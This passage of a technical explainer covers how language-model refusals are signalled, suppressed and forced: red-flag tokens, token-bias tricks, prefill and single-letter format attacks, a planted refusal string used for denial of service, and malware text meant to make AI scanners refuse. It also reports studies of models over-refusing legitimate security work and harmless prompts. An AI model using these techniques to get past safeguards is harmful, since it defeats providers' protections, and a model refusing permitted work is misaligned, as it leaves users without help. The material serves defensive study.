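The first part, C, is the sum of −log p(flag) over the positions up to the chosen one, so it falls as the model gives the flag a higher probability. D₁ keeps the flag from changing the text that follows. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's predictions after the flag and the original model's predictions for the same reply without the flag. D₂ makes the same comparison on harmless conversations, and its large weight keeps the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.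 No part of the loss makes harmful text more likely, so developers can add this training to a model that already refuses.

In testing, the server checked the flag's probability at every position and raised an alarm if it exceeded 0.001 for Llama 3.2 and Phi-3.5, or 0.01 for Mistral. Because these thresholds are so low, a reply can trigger the alarm without containing the flag. The researchers used the 159 harmful requests in HarmBench's separate test set and counted a defence as successful if the model refused or the alarm went off.

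| Attack | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filling | Writes an agreeable start to the reply | Defence nearly perfect on all three models |
| Sampling | Asks up to 16 times | Defence nearly perfect on all three models |
| Refusal ablation | Removes the internal direction linked to refusal | Flag still worked on Llama; attack succeeded on Mistral and Phi |
| Continuous attack | Adjusts the numbers that represent the input | Attack succeeded on Mistral; Llama's output was often too incoherent to judge |

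An attacker needs the model's weights for the last two. With the weights, the attacker can read the flagged text anyway, so a flag is of little use.

All four attacks aimed to get past the refusal, and none tried to lower the flag's probability. Gemini's defences against injected instructions looked far stronger before Google's researchers optimised attacks against them, and the flag could also prove weaker against attacks designed to suppress it. The false-alarm test was also small, with 159 harmless requests. Even if none had triggered the flag, the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 2%.

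Some providers let customers train their own copy of a model, and an attacker can use this to undo much of the safety training with about 100 harmful examples. Xhonneux and colleagues stored their changes to Llama's weights as a separate module, which the provider can add again after the customer's training. This restored much of the detection, although a stricter threshold still caused more false alarms. The module did little harm to legitimate training. A copy trained on school mathematics scored 61.0% without the module, 62.2% with it and 59.4% when the researchers applied it twice.

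The same experiment showed that the flag's position matters. For comparison, the researchers trained a model to write the flag only at the start of a reply. This model did about as well against pre-filling and sampling attacks, but much worse after an attacker trained it further.

Two related methods put the signal elsewhere. *STShield* (2025) has the model add "safe" or "harm" after its reply. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token throughout unsafe passages in a model's pretraining text. When the trained model writes a reply, the software steers it away from continuations that make this token likely.

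### Who else can write or block these tokens

A user may type the characters of a refusal token and ask the model to repeat them. The safe encoder converts those characters to ordinary tokens, so a program that checks for the reserved token's number ignores the repetition. Without the safe encoder, the model might output the reserved token, which would register as a refusal. The same applies to the IDK and red flag tokens.

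Users can also change the token's probability without writing it, because the probability depends on everything the model reads. If the supplier's customer claims to be a safety inspector, the refusal probability might fall from 0.30 to 0.10. In Maria's mailbox, the stranger's remark that she is always free on Thursdays might make an IDK token less likely. The red flag token is somewhat less exposed because its probability also depends on the reply, so a harmful answer can still trigger it when a customer disguises the request.

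Callers who use a model through a programming interface may have more direct control. Some services let them set a *token bias*, a number *b* that the software adds to a token's score before it converts the scores into probabilities. This changes a token's probability *p* to

> p′ = p·eᵇ / (p·eᵇ + 1 − p)

A bias of −5 lowers the refusal token's probability from 0.30 to 0.003, below both of the supplier's thresholds, while a bias of +5 raises it to 0.985, which forces a refusal. Providers should therefore keep control tokens off the list of tokens that callers may bias. Providers can still use bias for legitimate control. For example, a bias of 1.39 raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.63, which makes refusal the more likely choice, much as a threshold of 0.20 does. A caller who writes the start of the reply may also skip the position where the refusal token belongs, but the server can check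 for a red flag even within the caller's text.

Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can set the bias to any value or ignore the token, so refusal and red flag tokens offer no protection there. This matters less for the IDK token, because people who run a model themselves usually want to know when it is guessing. The exception is someone who uses the model to write for others and prefers confident answers.

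### Reading the probability on the server

A provider can block some of these routes by reading the refusal token's probability directly. The server already computes a probability for every possible token, so it can check this one before applying any bias from the caller, compare it with a threshold in its own settings, and record the result outside the reply. If the result is a refusal, the server inserts the token itself, lets the model write the explanation, and strips the token before sending the text.

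This arrangement moves the signal partly out-of-band. The server encodes it as a number that no text in the reply can overwrite, and delivers it by a route the caller cannot edit. The decision is still made in-band, as with the supplier's ALLOW field, so the false claim to be an inspector works as well as before.

The red flag method assumes this setting, in which the provider sees the probabilities and filters the token out. The provider also has to hide the flag's probability, or an attacker could use it as a guide, rewording a request until the value drops below the threshold. Removing the token from the list callers see may not be enough. If a service returned all the other probabilities unadjusted and they added up to 0.70, a caller could work out that the hidden token had 0.30.

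The recorded signal can also contradict the text. A model may write a helpful answer after a refusal token, or decline in words after the server has recorded an answer, as Mistral did when it wrote "unknown". A provider that relies on the token for its statistics should regularly check a sample of replies against the record.

### Thresholds in the prompt and in code

A simpler approach would be to tell the model the threshold and let it decide whether to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a threshold *t* and a scoring rule that gave 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for an abstention and 0 for a mistake. Under this rule, a model gains by answering only if its chance of being right is above *t*.

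At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The threshold had little effect even when the prompt stated the probability that a given answer was correct, so poor self-knowledge does not fully explain the result. Larger models may do better. In earlier work that Moon cites, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they scored lower than a model that always abstains.

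A threshold in code avoids this problem, because raising it can never make the program release more answers. The developer still has to choose the threshold from data. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds on half of a test set and applied them to the other half, where the abstention rate was within 1.2 points of the target on average. Thresholds transfer less well to different questions. Moon had the models estimate whether their own answers were true, adjusted these estimates on TriviaQA, and used them with a threshold of 0.75 on PopQA. This worked worse than simply offering "I abstain". The supplier would therefore have to recheck its threshold whenever it served a new kind of customer.

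Just offering models a way to abstain can also produce abstentions that have little to do with uncertainty. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models could label statements true, false or "Unknown", and they often chose "Unknown" for statements they could have judged correctly. When the researchers replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean", models chose it at a rate within 6.2 points of the rate for "Unknown".

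### Three ways to leave a conversation

In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) compared three channels a model could use to signal that it was leaving a conversation, which they call a "bail". They wanted to know when models would leave if they could, partly because some researchers think AI systems may have interests that matter morally. In the first method, the model could call a tool, and in the second, it could write the string SWITCHCONVERSATION in its reply. In the third, the software asked the model after a reply whether it wanted to leave, then removed the question and answer from the conversation.

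The researchers ran three open models on real conversations between people and OpenAI's models. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the method. These rates are probably too high because the transcripts contained another model's replies, which raised the exit rate by up to a factor of four in a separate test.

The direct question also produced many false exits. Of the 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B appeared to leave, 1,852 (22%) were mistakes. In some, the user had asked the model to translate or rewrite text, and the model treated the question about leaving as more of that text. In others, the user had forgotten to attach a document, and the model treated the question as the document. Asking the model to confirm its choice caught 3 of these mistakes, or 166 when the model reasoned in writing first. With both corrections, Ensign and colleagues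 estimate that the true rates lie between 0.06% and 7%.

They compare the methods as follows.

| Property | Tool | String | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds little computing cost | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software can measure it directly from token probabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Works on models without tool support | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unaffected by the order of the options | Yes | Yes | No |
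| Model does not forget the option in long conversations | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves the system message and context unchanged | No | No | Yes |
| Stays out of the text that users see | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Few false exits | Yes | Yes | No |

Like other signals in prose, the string was hard to remove cleanly from replies. Models also sometimes changed its capitalisation, so the researchers had to ignore case when matching it. Software can filter out a tool call more easily, although the model may still mention the tool in its text. In some models, the order of the options strongly affected answers to the direct question. On a set of neutral prompts, one small model left 59% of the time when the option to leave came first and 11% when it came second.

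The method also affected which conversations a model left, whereas changing the wording within one method mostly affected how often it left. Moving the direct question into the system message produced a fourth pattern of exits. The researchers could not explain these differences. A developer who tests a signal in one form and deploys it in another therefore cannot assume that the model will use it at the same rate or in the same cases.

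A model may also use a channel for something other than its stated purpose. As a control, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word. The model called it to avoid answering awkward requests, so the tool worked as an unintended refusal signal.

Exits and refusals also often occurred separately. In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left without refusing anything. The researchers also tried *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, on two Qwen models. The jailbreaks tended to reduce refusals but increase exits. With some jailbreaks, the models left without refusing in as many as 34% of cases, compared with 2% or less without them. A service that counted exits as refusals would therefore have recorded more refusals when its models were refusing less.

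## Preventing a refusal from being suppressed

Most models still refuse in ordinary sentences, and whether they refuse depends heavily on how the reply begins. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, and the model predicts every later token from what the reply already contains. A reply that opens with a refusal therefore usually continues as one, but the refusal may never appear if the reply opens with something else.

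### How the opening came to carry the refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named this problem *shallow safety alignment*. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. When they made the base version of the model, which had no safety training, start its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training had to supply little more than the first words.

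The researchers also compared the two versions' predictions at each position in a harmful answer. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. The chat model had learned not to start such an answer, but not to stop one. The probability of a complete harmful answer is a product:

> p(answer | request) = p(opening | request) × p(rest | request, opening)

Suppose the opening has a probability of 0.001, and the rest has a probability of 0.9 given that opening. The complete answer has a probability of 0.0009, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. Once the opening is in place, the probability of getting the complete answer rises to 0.9.

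Qi and colleagues suggest that training data encourages this shortcut. People who write example replies do not naturally start answering a harmful request and then refuse it. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, but a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little chance to correct what would follow one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more general explanation. Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. After "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well, so those later tokens teach it little. They prove that if the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions there, which measures how much a small change to the parameters would alter them, stays below

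> C × √(2ε)

where C limits how strongly the parameters can affect the model's scores. With ε at 0.02, the limit is 0.2 C. But on the two Llama models they measured, later tokens had an average probability of only about 0.5. At that value the limit is C, which holds for any prediction at all. The theorem therefore describes an idealised case, which the measurements support only loosely.

Later work has also traced refusal to specific parts of a model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites two such studies. One traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and the other attributed over 90% of the effect to 5% of neurons. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such evidence comes from selected models and settings, and does not establish that safety training changes only a model's style.

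### When someone else writes the start of the reply

A caller can suppress a refusal by prefilling the start of the model's reply, where the refusal would normally appear. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) reports that a harmful 25-token prefill cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% on several models.

The simplest defence is to stop developers from prefilling, or writing the start of the model's reply, and Anthropic has done so on several models. Its earlier guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling to enforce formats, skip preambles and keep a character consistent. Qi and colleagues had warned in 2024 that attackers could use the same interface. According to Laravel News, a site for web developers, Claude Opus 4.6 rejects prefilled requests, and developers should use structured outputs or system message instructions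 instead. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the same restriction for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, and warn that prefilled requests can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

The entries for these models do not give a reason for the change. Safety is a plausible reason, but the motive may be partly technical. The entry for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 announces the change alongside a rule that the model's reasoning is always on, and a reply that has to begin with that reasoning has no obvious place for an opening written by the caller. Callers of these models can no longer displace a refusal by writing the start of the reply. Anyone running an open-weight model controls the whole token stream, so providers cannot remove the option there.

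### When the format leaves no room to refuse

A caller can also suppress a refusal without writing any of the reply, by asking for a format that does not include one. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this with WMDP, a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each question both as multiple choice, with an instruction to reply with a single letter, and as an open question without the options. Llama answered each open question ten times and Qwen eight times.

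The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they refused the open version most of the time. They also chose the right letter about as often on questions they tended to refuse in the open version as on questions they always answered. The models therefore had the knowledge they declined to state.

To find the cause, the researchers added the parts of the multiple-choice prompt one at a time. They measured the probability that Llama's reply would start with "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals to the open questions and 1.7% of its other replies. For questions that Llama usually refused when they were asked in open form, this probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. Adding a sentence that said one option was correct left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The instruction to reply with only a letter lowered it to about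 0.05, whether the instruction was in the system message or the user message.

Measurements inside Llama suggest that the model settles on an answer letter before a refusal can form. On open questions, the refusal signal built up gradually from about layer 11. On multiple-choice questions, the model settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal signal never formed. When the researchers disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letter, the probability of a refusal rose from about 0.008 to 0.05. This is evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but disabling those heads did not restore most of the refusal. On Qwen, disabling the corresponding heads did not restore any of it. Larger models may also behave differently.

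A single letter reveals less than a written explanation, so answering with one is not always a mistake. The result matters more for people who test models, since a multiple-choice score measures what a model knows and may not show whether it would refuse. It also affects ordinary applications. If the chemical supplier has a model sort each enquiry into one of three categories and reply with that category's letter, the model has no valid way to decline.

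The supplier could add a fourth letter for refusals or, better, a separate refusal field in the response. Epifantsev and colleagues did not test either remedy. Offering a way to abstain can produce abstentions, so the supplier should also check how often the model uses the new option for harmless enquiries.

A caller who forces the model to use a tool also imposes a format, because the reply must be a tool call. The model rejects such requests, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, which again does not cite safety as the reason. Developers can still let the model choose whether to call a tool and require that any call it makes follow a fixed structure.

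### Training models to refuse at any point

Developers can also train a model to return to refusing after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful request led to a refusal. In half of the training cases, they placed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. Ordinary training data does not contain such text because it is incoherent, breaking off an answer to apologise. They also mixed in harmless requests to preserve the model's usual behaviour.

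On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the training cut the success rate of harmful openings of 5 to 40 tokens from between 42% and 57% to between 3% and 5%. The model's score on a standard measure of the quality of its ordinary replies fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training helped less against prompts that a program had optimised to get past the refusal, whose success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.

Zhang and colleagues found that such training mostly makes the model fail later in the reply. A version of Gemma 2 trained this way refused only 47% to 61% of requests after harmful openings of 500 tokens. Just 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions reduced the refusal rate at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

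Depth is also not enough if harmful text can appear after a refusal has begun. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and measured how often it continued 50 tokens of harmful text. Their own method tries 32 random positions within a refusal, finds the one where the model is most likely to continue the harmful text, and trains the model to refuse from there.

| Further training | Attack success, harmful text at the start | Attack success, harmful text within a refusal |
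|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text at the worst position | 11.0% | 3.4% |

With 100 tokens of harmful text at the start, both of the stronger methods still failed about 21% of the time.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes the internal direction linked to refusal at random layers and positions during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on it. The method also places 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before some refusals. It reduced attack success by about 95% across four families of open models and six kinds of attack. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between positions 20 and 100.

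Another approach, used in *ShallowDefend* (2026), has the model assess the user's intent and then write a decision token before it replies. The training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, not only at the first words of a refusal. This protects the decision if the model writes the assessment, but a caller who can write the start of the model's turn could presumably supply a false one.

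Customers who train their own copy of a model can also suppress refusals. Because the first tokens are so important to a refusal, a defender can make this harder by protecting them during training. Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens much more than later changes. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 4.6% of harmful requests with the penalty and 88.9% without it. The penalty usually did little harm to legitimate customers' results, although it lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 41.7% to 37.4%.

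### Reinserting the assistant marker

Zhang and colleagues' own defence, *Any-Depth Alignment*, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. In ordinary safety training, a refusal comes right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They found that the model's assessment of harm is easiest to read at this marker, and that inserting the marker again mid-reply makes the model reassess whether the content is harmful.

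In the first version, the server pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the conversation. It adds the assistant marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the server sends the refusal and stops the original reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply. Without this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens. With the check, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

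In the second version, the server adds the marker to the copy, runs the model once and applies a linear probe at the marker. If the probe detects harm, the server stops the reply. The probe identified harmful conversations with over 99.5% accuracy in validation, and worked less well when applied to the last ordinary token of the reply. Harm also became easier to detect as the reply grew longer, because the answer to a disguised request shows the harm even though the request can look innocent.

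The table compares the defences on Gemma 2 after harmful openings of 500 tokens, across four sets of harmful requests. The last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

| Defence | Harmful replies stopped | Harmless requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training to recover after a harmful opening | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
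| Separate classifier (Granite Guardian 3.3) | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |
| Reinserted marker, reading the text | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Reinserted marker, reading a probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The first two figures in the last column count the model's own refusals, and the others count the check's alarms. The probe therefore adds few false alarms, but it does not make Gemma itself any less likely to refuse harmless requests.

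The probe also survived further training better than the model's written refusals did. After 1,000 steps on harmless instructions, it still stopped more than 99% of replies that began with 100 tokens of harmful text. After training on harmful examples, it stopped about 90% on Gemma 2 and nearly all on Llama 2.

The reinserted marker is an in-band signal, since it enters the same stream as the harmful text. It relies on the same authority that makes a forged turn dangerous, but here the serving program is entitled to write it and does so on a copy that the caller cannot edit. The probe's result then travels out-of-band, from the activations to the program that stops the reply. The red flag token also allows a check mid-reply, but the model needs special training to produce it.

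Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the conversation is. Checking a 1,000-token reply every 25 tokens would add about one second, while checking every 100 tokens would add a quarter of a second. With the longer interval, up to 100 tokens of harmful text could reach the user before the server stops, unless it holds back each stretch until the check is complete.

The attacks in the study targeted the model's refusal, not the probe, so an attacker who optimises text against the probe may evade it more often. As with the probes for misattributed roles, only whoever runs the model can use this one, and they can also leave it out.

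## Preventing outsiders from forcing a refusal

Some attackers want a system to refuse. If a model screens files for malware, forcing it to refuse may get a malicious file past the check. A forced refusal can also stop a service from working for everyone else. Until about May 2026, anyone could force Anthropic's Claude models to refuse with one fixed string of characters.

### A test string that worked for everyone

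Starting with Claude 4, Anthropic ran classifiers on replies while the model was still writing them. If a classifier detected a policy violation, the reply stopped partway and the server reported a refusal in a separate field, the stop reason. Anthropic warned developers in its documentation that the refusal would come without an explanation. Their applications had to handle the incomplete reply, write their own message to the user and clean up the conversation.

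Anthropic documented a long string that always produced a refusal, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals without writing a request that broke the rules and hoping a classifier caught it. *The Refusal String Attack*, a post by an AI agent called Tom, compares the string to the EICAR test file, a harmless string that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can check that their scanner works.

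But the string also worked when it appeared in other text the model read. Frichette's *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists places where an outsider could plant it, including support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and group chats. If the stranger who wrote to Maria had pasted it below his question about Thursday, her assistant would have stopped before answering any of her mail.

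The string could also cause refusals after the first one. A chat application usually resends the whole conversation with each new request, so once the string was in the history, every later request contained it. Anthropic told developers to remove or change the refused turn to stop further refusals. If Maria's application had kept the stranger's email in the conversation, her assistant would have refused the next day too, even if she only asked about the weather.

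### Who planted the string

Website owners used the string to keep Claude away from their pages. cerement.codeberg.page's *of agents and refusals* (13 February 2026), which contains the string, mentions that it had circulated a few days earlier. Aphyr, a blogger fed up with AI-generated spam, put it on every page of his site. When he asked Claude about one of those pages, the chat paused with a notice that safety filters had flagged it. The method did not always work, because Claude often read an older stored copy of a page and, in Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside the HTML tag for computer code.

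Tom, the agent that wrote about EICAR, runs on Claude. A scheduled program regularly fetched Tom's Wikipedia talk page, where someone left the string with the comment "well, it's time to test the claude killswitch." From then on, each session that read the page ended without an error message. The logs showed usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent was misbehaving, so investigators first removed its Wikipedia task. The sessions kept failing, probably because earlier runs had left the string in the stored context. It took twelve hours to find the cause.

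Malware authors also used the string, according to Frichette, who cites a report on "vibe reversing" malware. He describes how a customer of a shared service could force refusals in their own session to escape an automated compliance check. Olejnik's *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* describes a similar problem with automated audits. A company could submit a design document with the string in a footer, which would end the run before any check took place. Unless the auditing program treats such a stop as an error, the record can look as if the audit finished normally.

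Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour as of May 2026, and the string no longer triggers a refusal.

The server delivered the refusal out-of-band by setting the stop reason, which no text in the reply could change. But anyone who wrote text that the model read could trigger a refusal by including the string. The string was too long to appear in ordinary writing by chance, so the design avoided talk-off, the accidental triggering that troubled telephone engineers. It did not protect against deliberate use, because the server did not check whether the string came from the developer or from a web page. Encoding outside text without reserved tokens would not have helped, because the string's characters would still have been in the text.

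### Malware that provokes a refusal

An attacker can also force refusals without a test string, by planting text that triggers a model's safety measures. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) found in *Hoist with His Own Petard* that documents planted in the collection an assistant searches could make it refuse ordinary questions, with a success rate above 60% in many settings.

Malware authors have tried to force AI scanners to refuse. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software company JFrog, analysed a version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. The file opened with text about classified weapons documents, intended to make the scanner refuse before it reported anything. Other malware has instead included statements to the scanner that the file is harmless.

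Cohen gave the file to several models in different ways. Claude's safety layer blocked the analysis every time, while Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model start to identify the suspicious code before the safety layer replaced its analysis with a refusal. The models could do the analysis, so a more capable model would not necessarily have fixed the problem.

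A second case followed in August 2026, as Markovic (2026) reported in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. The security company ESET had found a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a decoy request about nuclear weapons, placed in a comment so that it had no effect on how the script ran. ESET describes the request as an attempt to stop an AI scanner and does not report whether it worked.

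*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often such text works. Fetterman's team at the security company Cisco Talos collected 84 malware samples from January 2025 to July 2026 that contained text addressed to AI tools. The best techniques turned the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This figure covers more than forced refusals, because the samples also include false assurances. The earliest one claimed in a comment that the script only generated prime numbers, and that comment later appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four groups or individuals. Copying such text takes little effort, so attackers may use it even if it usually fails.

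### Legitimate requests in an attacker's vocabulary

A request can also trigger a refusal that nobody intended. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These models date from 2024, and the refusal figures include replies that gave only vague general advice.

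| Feature of the request | Refusal rate with it | Refusal rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Security vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% | 11.2% |
| A statement that the user has authorisation | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| A statement of authorisation, in requests with security vocabulary | 50.0% | 28.7% |

Models refused requests with security vocabulary 2.72 times as often as other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but the rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained these words. The comparison group was everything else the students asked, so some of the difference may come from what they wanted rather than how they phrased it. By the same arithmetic, the 50% in the last row is based on only about ten requests.

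The words alone also predicted refusals poorly. The researchers trained one classifier to predict refusals using only whether a request contained security vocabulary or a statement of authorisation. It scored a refused request above an answered one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used a numerical representation of the whole request did so 83% of the time. The models therefore seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which a defender cannot avoid by changing a word or two.

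Stating one's authorisation made a refusal more likely. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such statements because attackers often make them falsely. When the researchers rephrased refused requests to leave the statement out, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of this fall may be chance, since a model sometimes answers the same request on the second try. Still, a developer should not assume that a system message such as "you are authorised to analyse threats" will reduce refusals.

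The models refused most often on some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs. A student could rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but an automated agent may be unable to do either. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent could leave a system exposed while reporting that the task is complete.

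### Injection defences that reject harmless text

Training a model to resist prompt injection can make it refuse more harmless requests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested two such training methods, StruQ and SecAlign. They put two harmless questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, into one prompt and measured how often the model refused each.

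| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues explain that attacks in the training data often came late in the prompt, so the models learned to treat a late instruction as an attack. Someone who asks such a model two questions at once may get only one answer.

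They also tested five guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen a prompt before the main model reads it. They used 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override", then removed those words and tested the prompts again.

| Guard model | Rejected ordinary harmless prompts | Rejected prompts with attack words | Rejected the same prompts without those words |
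|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns of results compare the same prompts with and without the attack words. The difference is 11 points for Lakera Guard, 30 for ProtectAI v2, and less than one for Deepset, which rejected most of these prompts anyway. An outsider who can add a few words to a document can therefore make some guard models much more likely to reject it, while barely affecting others. Li and colleagues emphasise the difference between the first two columns, which reaches 49 points for Lakera Guard, but those columns compare different prompts.

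### How to limit forced refusals

A provider that offers a test refusal should let developers request it through a parameter, a setting sent alongside the text. The application sets the parameters, so nothing in an email or web page can change them, just as a supplier's name cannot become a command in a parameterised query. Relma Black, a reader of Aphyr's blog, predicted that Anthropic would make such a change. The provider should also limit the parameter to test accounts, in case someone leaves it on in a live service. Developers whose provider offers no such parameter can write a small program that imitates the server and returns a recorded refusal.

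A parameter removes only the artificial trigger. If a fixed string can still cause refusals, the application can filter it out of all outside text before the model reads it. The maintainers of the agent Tom did this by replacing the string with a harmless placeholder. Tom also submitted a filter for fetched pages and search results to NanoClaw, the software it runs on.

Filtering works much worse against ordinary wording, because nobody can list every passage that might provoke a refusal. A filter that removed all security vocabulary would also remove text that a defender's assistant needs to read. In a malware scanner, the planted text is itself evidence, so the scanner should record it before removing it. Fetterman points out that such text has to be in plain language to work, which makes it detectable, and Cohen recommends treating it as a warning sign whatever the model concludes.

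Cohen also advises developers to put the file in a clearly marked block and tell the model that everything inside is material to analyse. This may prevent some of the model's own refusals, but it is less likely to help against a separate safety layer, which he says evaluates the whole input together, including the block.

Since some forced refusals will get through, the application should handle each document in a separate request. Olejnik recommends this so that one refusal cannot suppress a whole batch. It also limits the damage from accidental refusals. Suppose each of 50 harmless emails has an independent 1% chance of provoking one. If the assistant reads them all in one request, it has a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of answering none of them. If it reads them separately, it will miss an average of one email every two batches. But the application then has to send its instructions 50 times,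 and the model cannot compare the emails.

After a refusal, the application has to remove the cause from the conversation before continuing. If the refusal came right after a tool result, that result is the likely cause, and the application can replace it with a note that it withheld a document. If the result contained many documents, the application can retry with half of them at a time. Finding a single email that triggers refusals among 50 takes at most six rounds of halving. The application also has to remove the text from stored summaries and notes, or it may return in the next session, as seems to have happened with Tom. Frichette also suggests an alert for sudden increases in refusals, which might have shortened the twelve-hour search.

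Automatic removal should apply only to text from outsiders. If the user's own request caused the refusal, an application that kept removing text and retrying until it got an answer would help the user get past the safety measures.

A program that uses a model as a check should never count a refusal as a pass. Olejnik recommends recording the result as "assessment incomplete" and trying another method. A malware scanner could let a package through only if the model explicitly clears it, and send everything else to conventional tools, which do not react to the planted text. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, notes that fixed detection rules and tests of a program's behaviour still work on such files. In Cohen's case, one clue was that a package supposedly containing only type definitions ran a program when installed.

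ESET goes further and advises against relying on any single model to decide that code is safe, since a model can also give a wrong answer. It also warns that attackers could cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review. If every file with an incomplete check went to a person, someone who can easily force refusals could fill the reviewers' queue. Automated tools should therefore examine these files first and pass on only the ones they cannot settle.

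## Deciding on refusals with a separate classifier or probe

A caller can suppress a model's own refusal by prefilling the start of the reply or requiring a rigid format, and an outsider can force a refusal with planted text. Large providers therefore add a separate program that decides whether an exchange may continue. This program may be an *input classifier*, which reads the prompt before the model replies; an *output classifier*, which reads the reply as the model writes it; or a *harm probe*, which reads the model's internal activations as the role probes do, but estimates harm instead of authorship. The program sends its decision directly to the server, so delivery is out-of-band, but the decision still depends on text that outsiders write.

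### What each design reads

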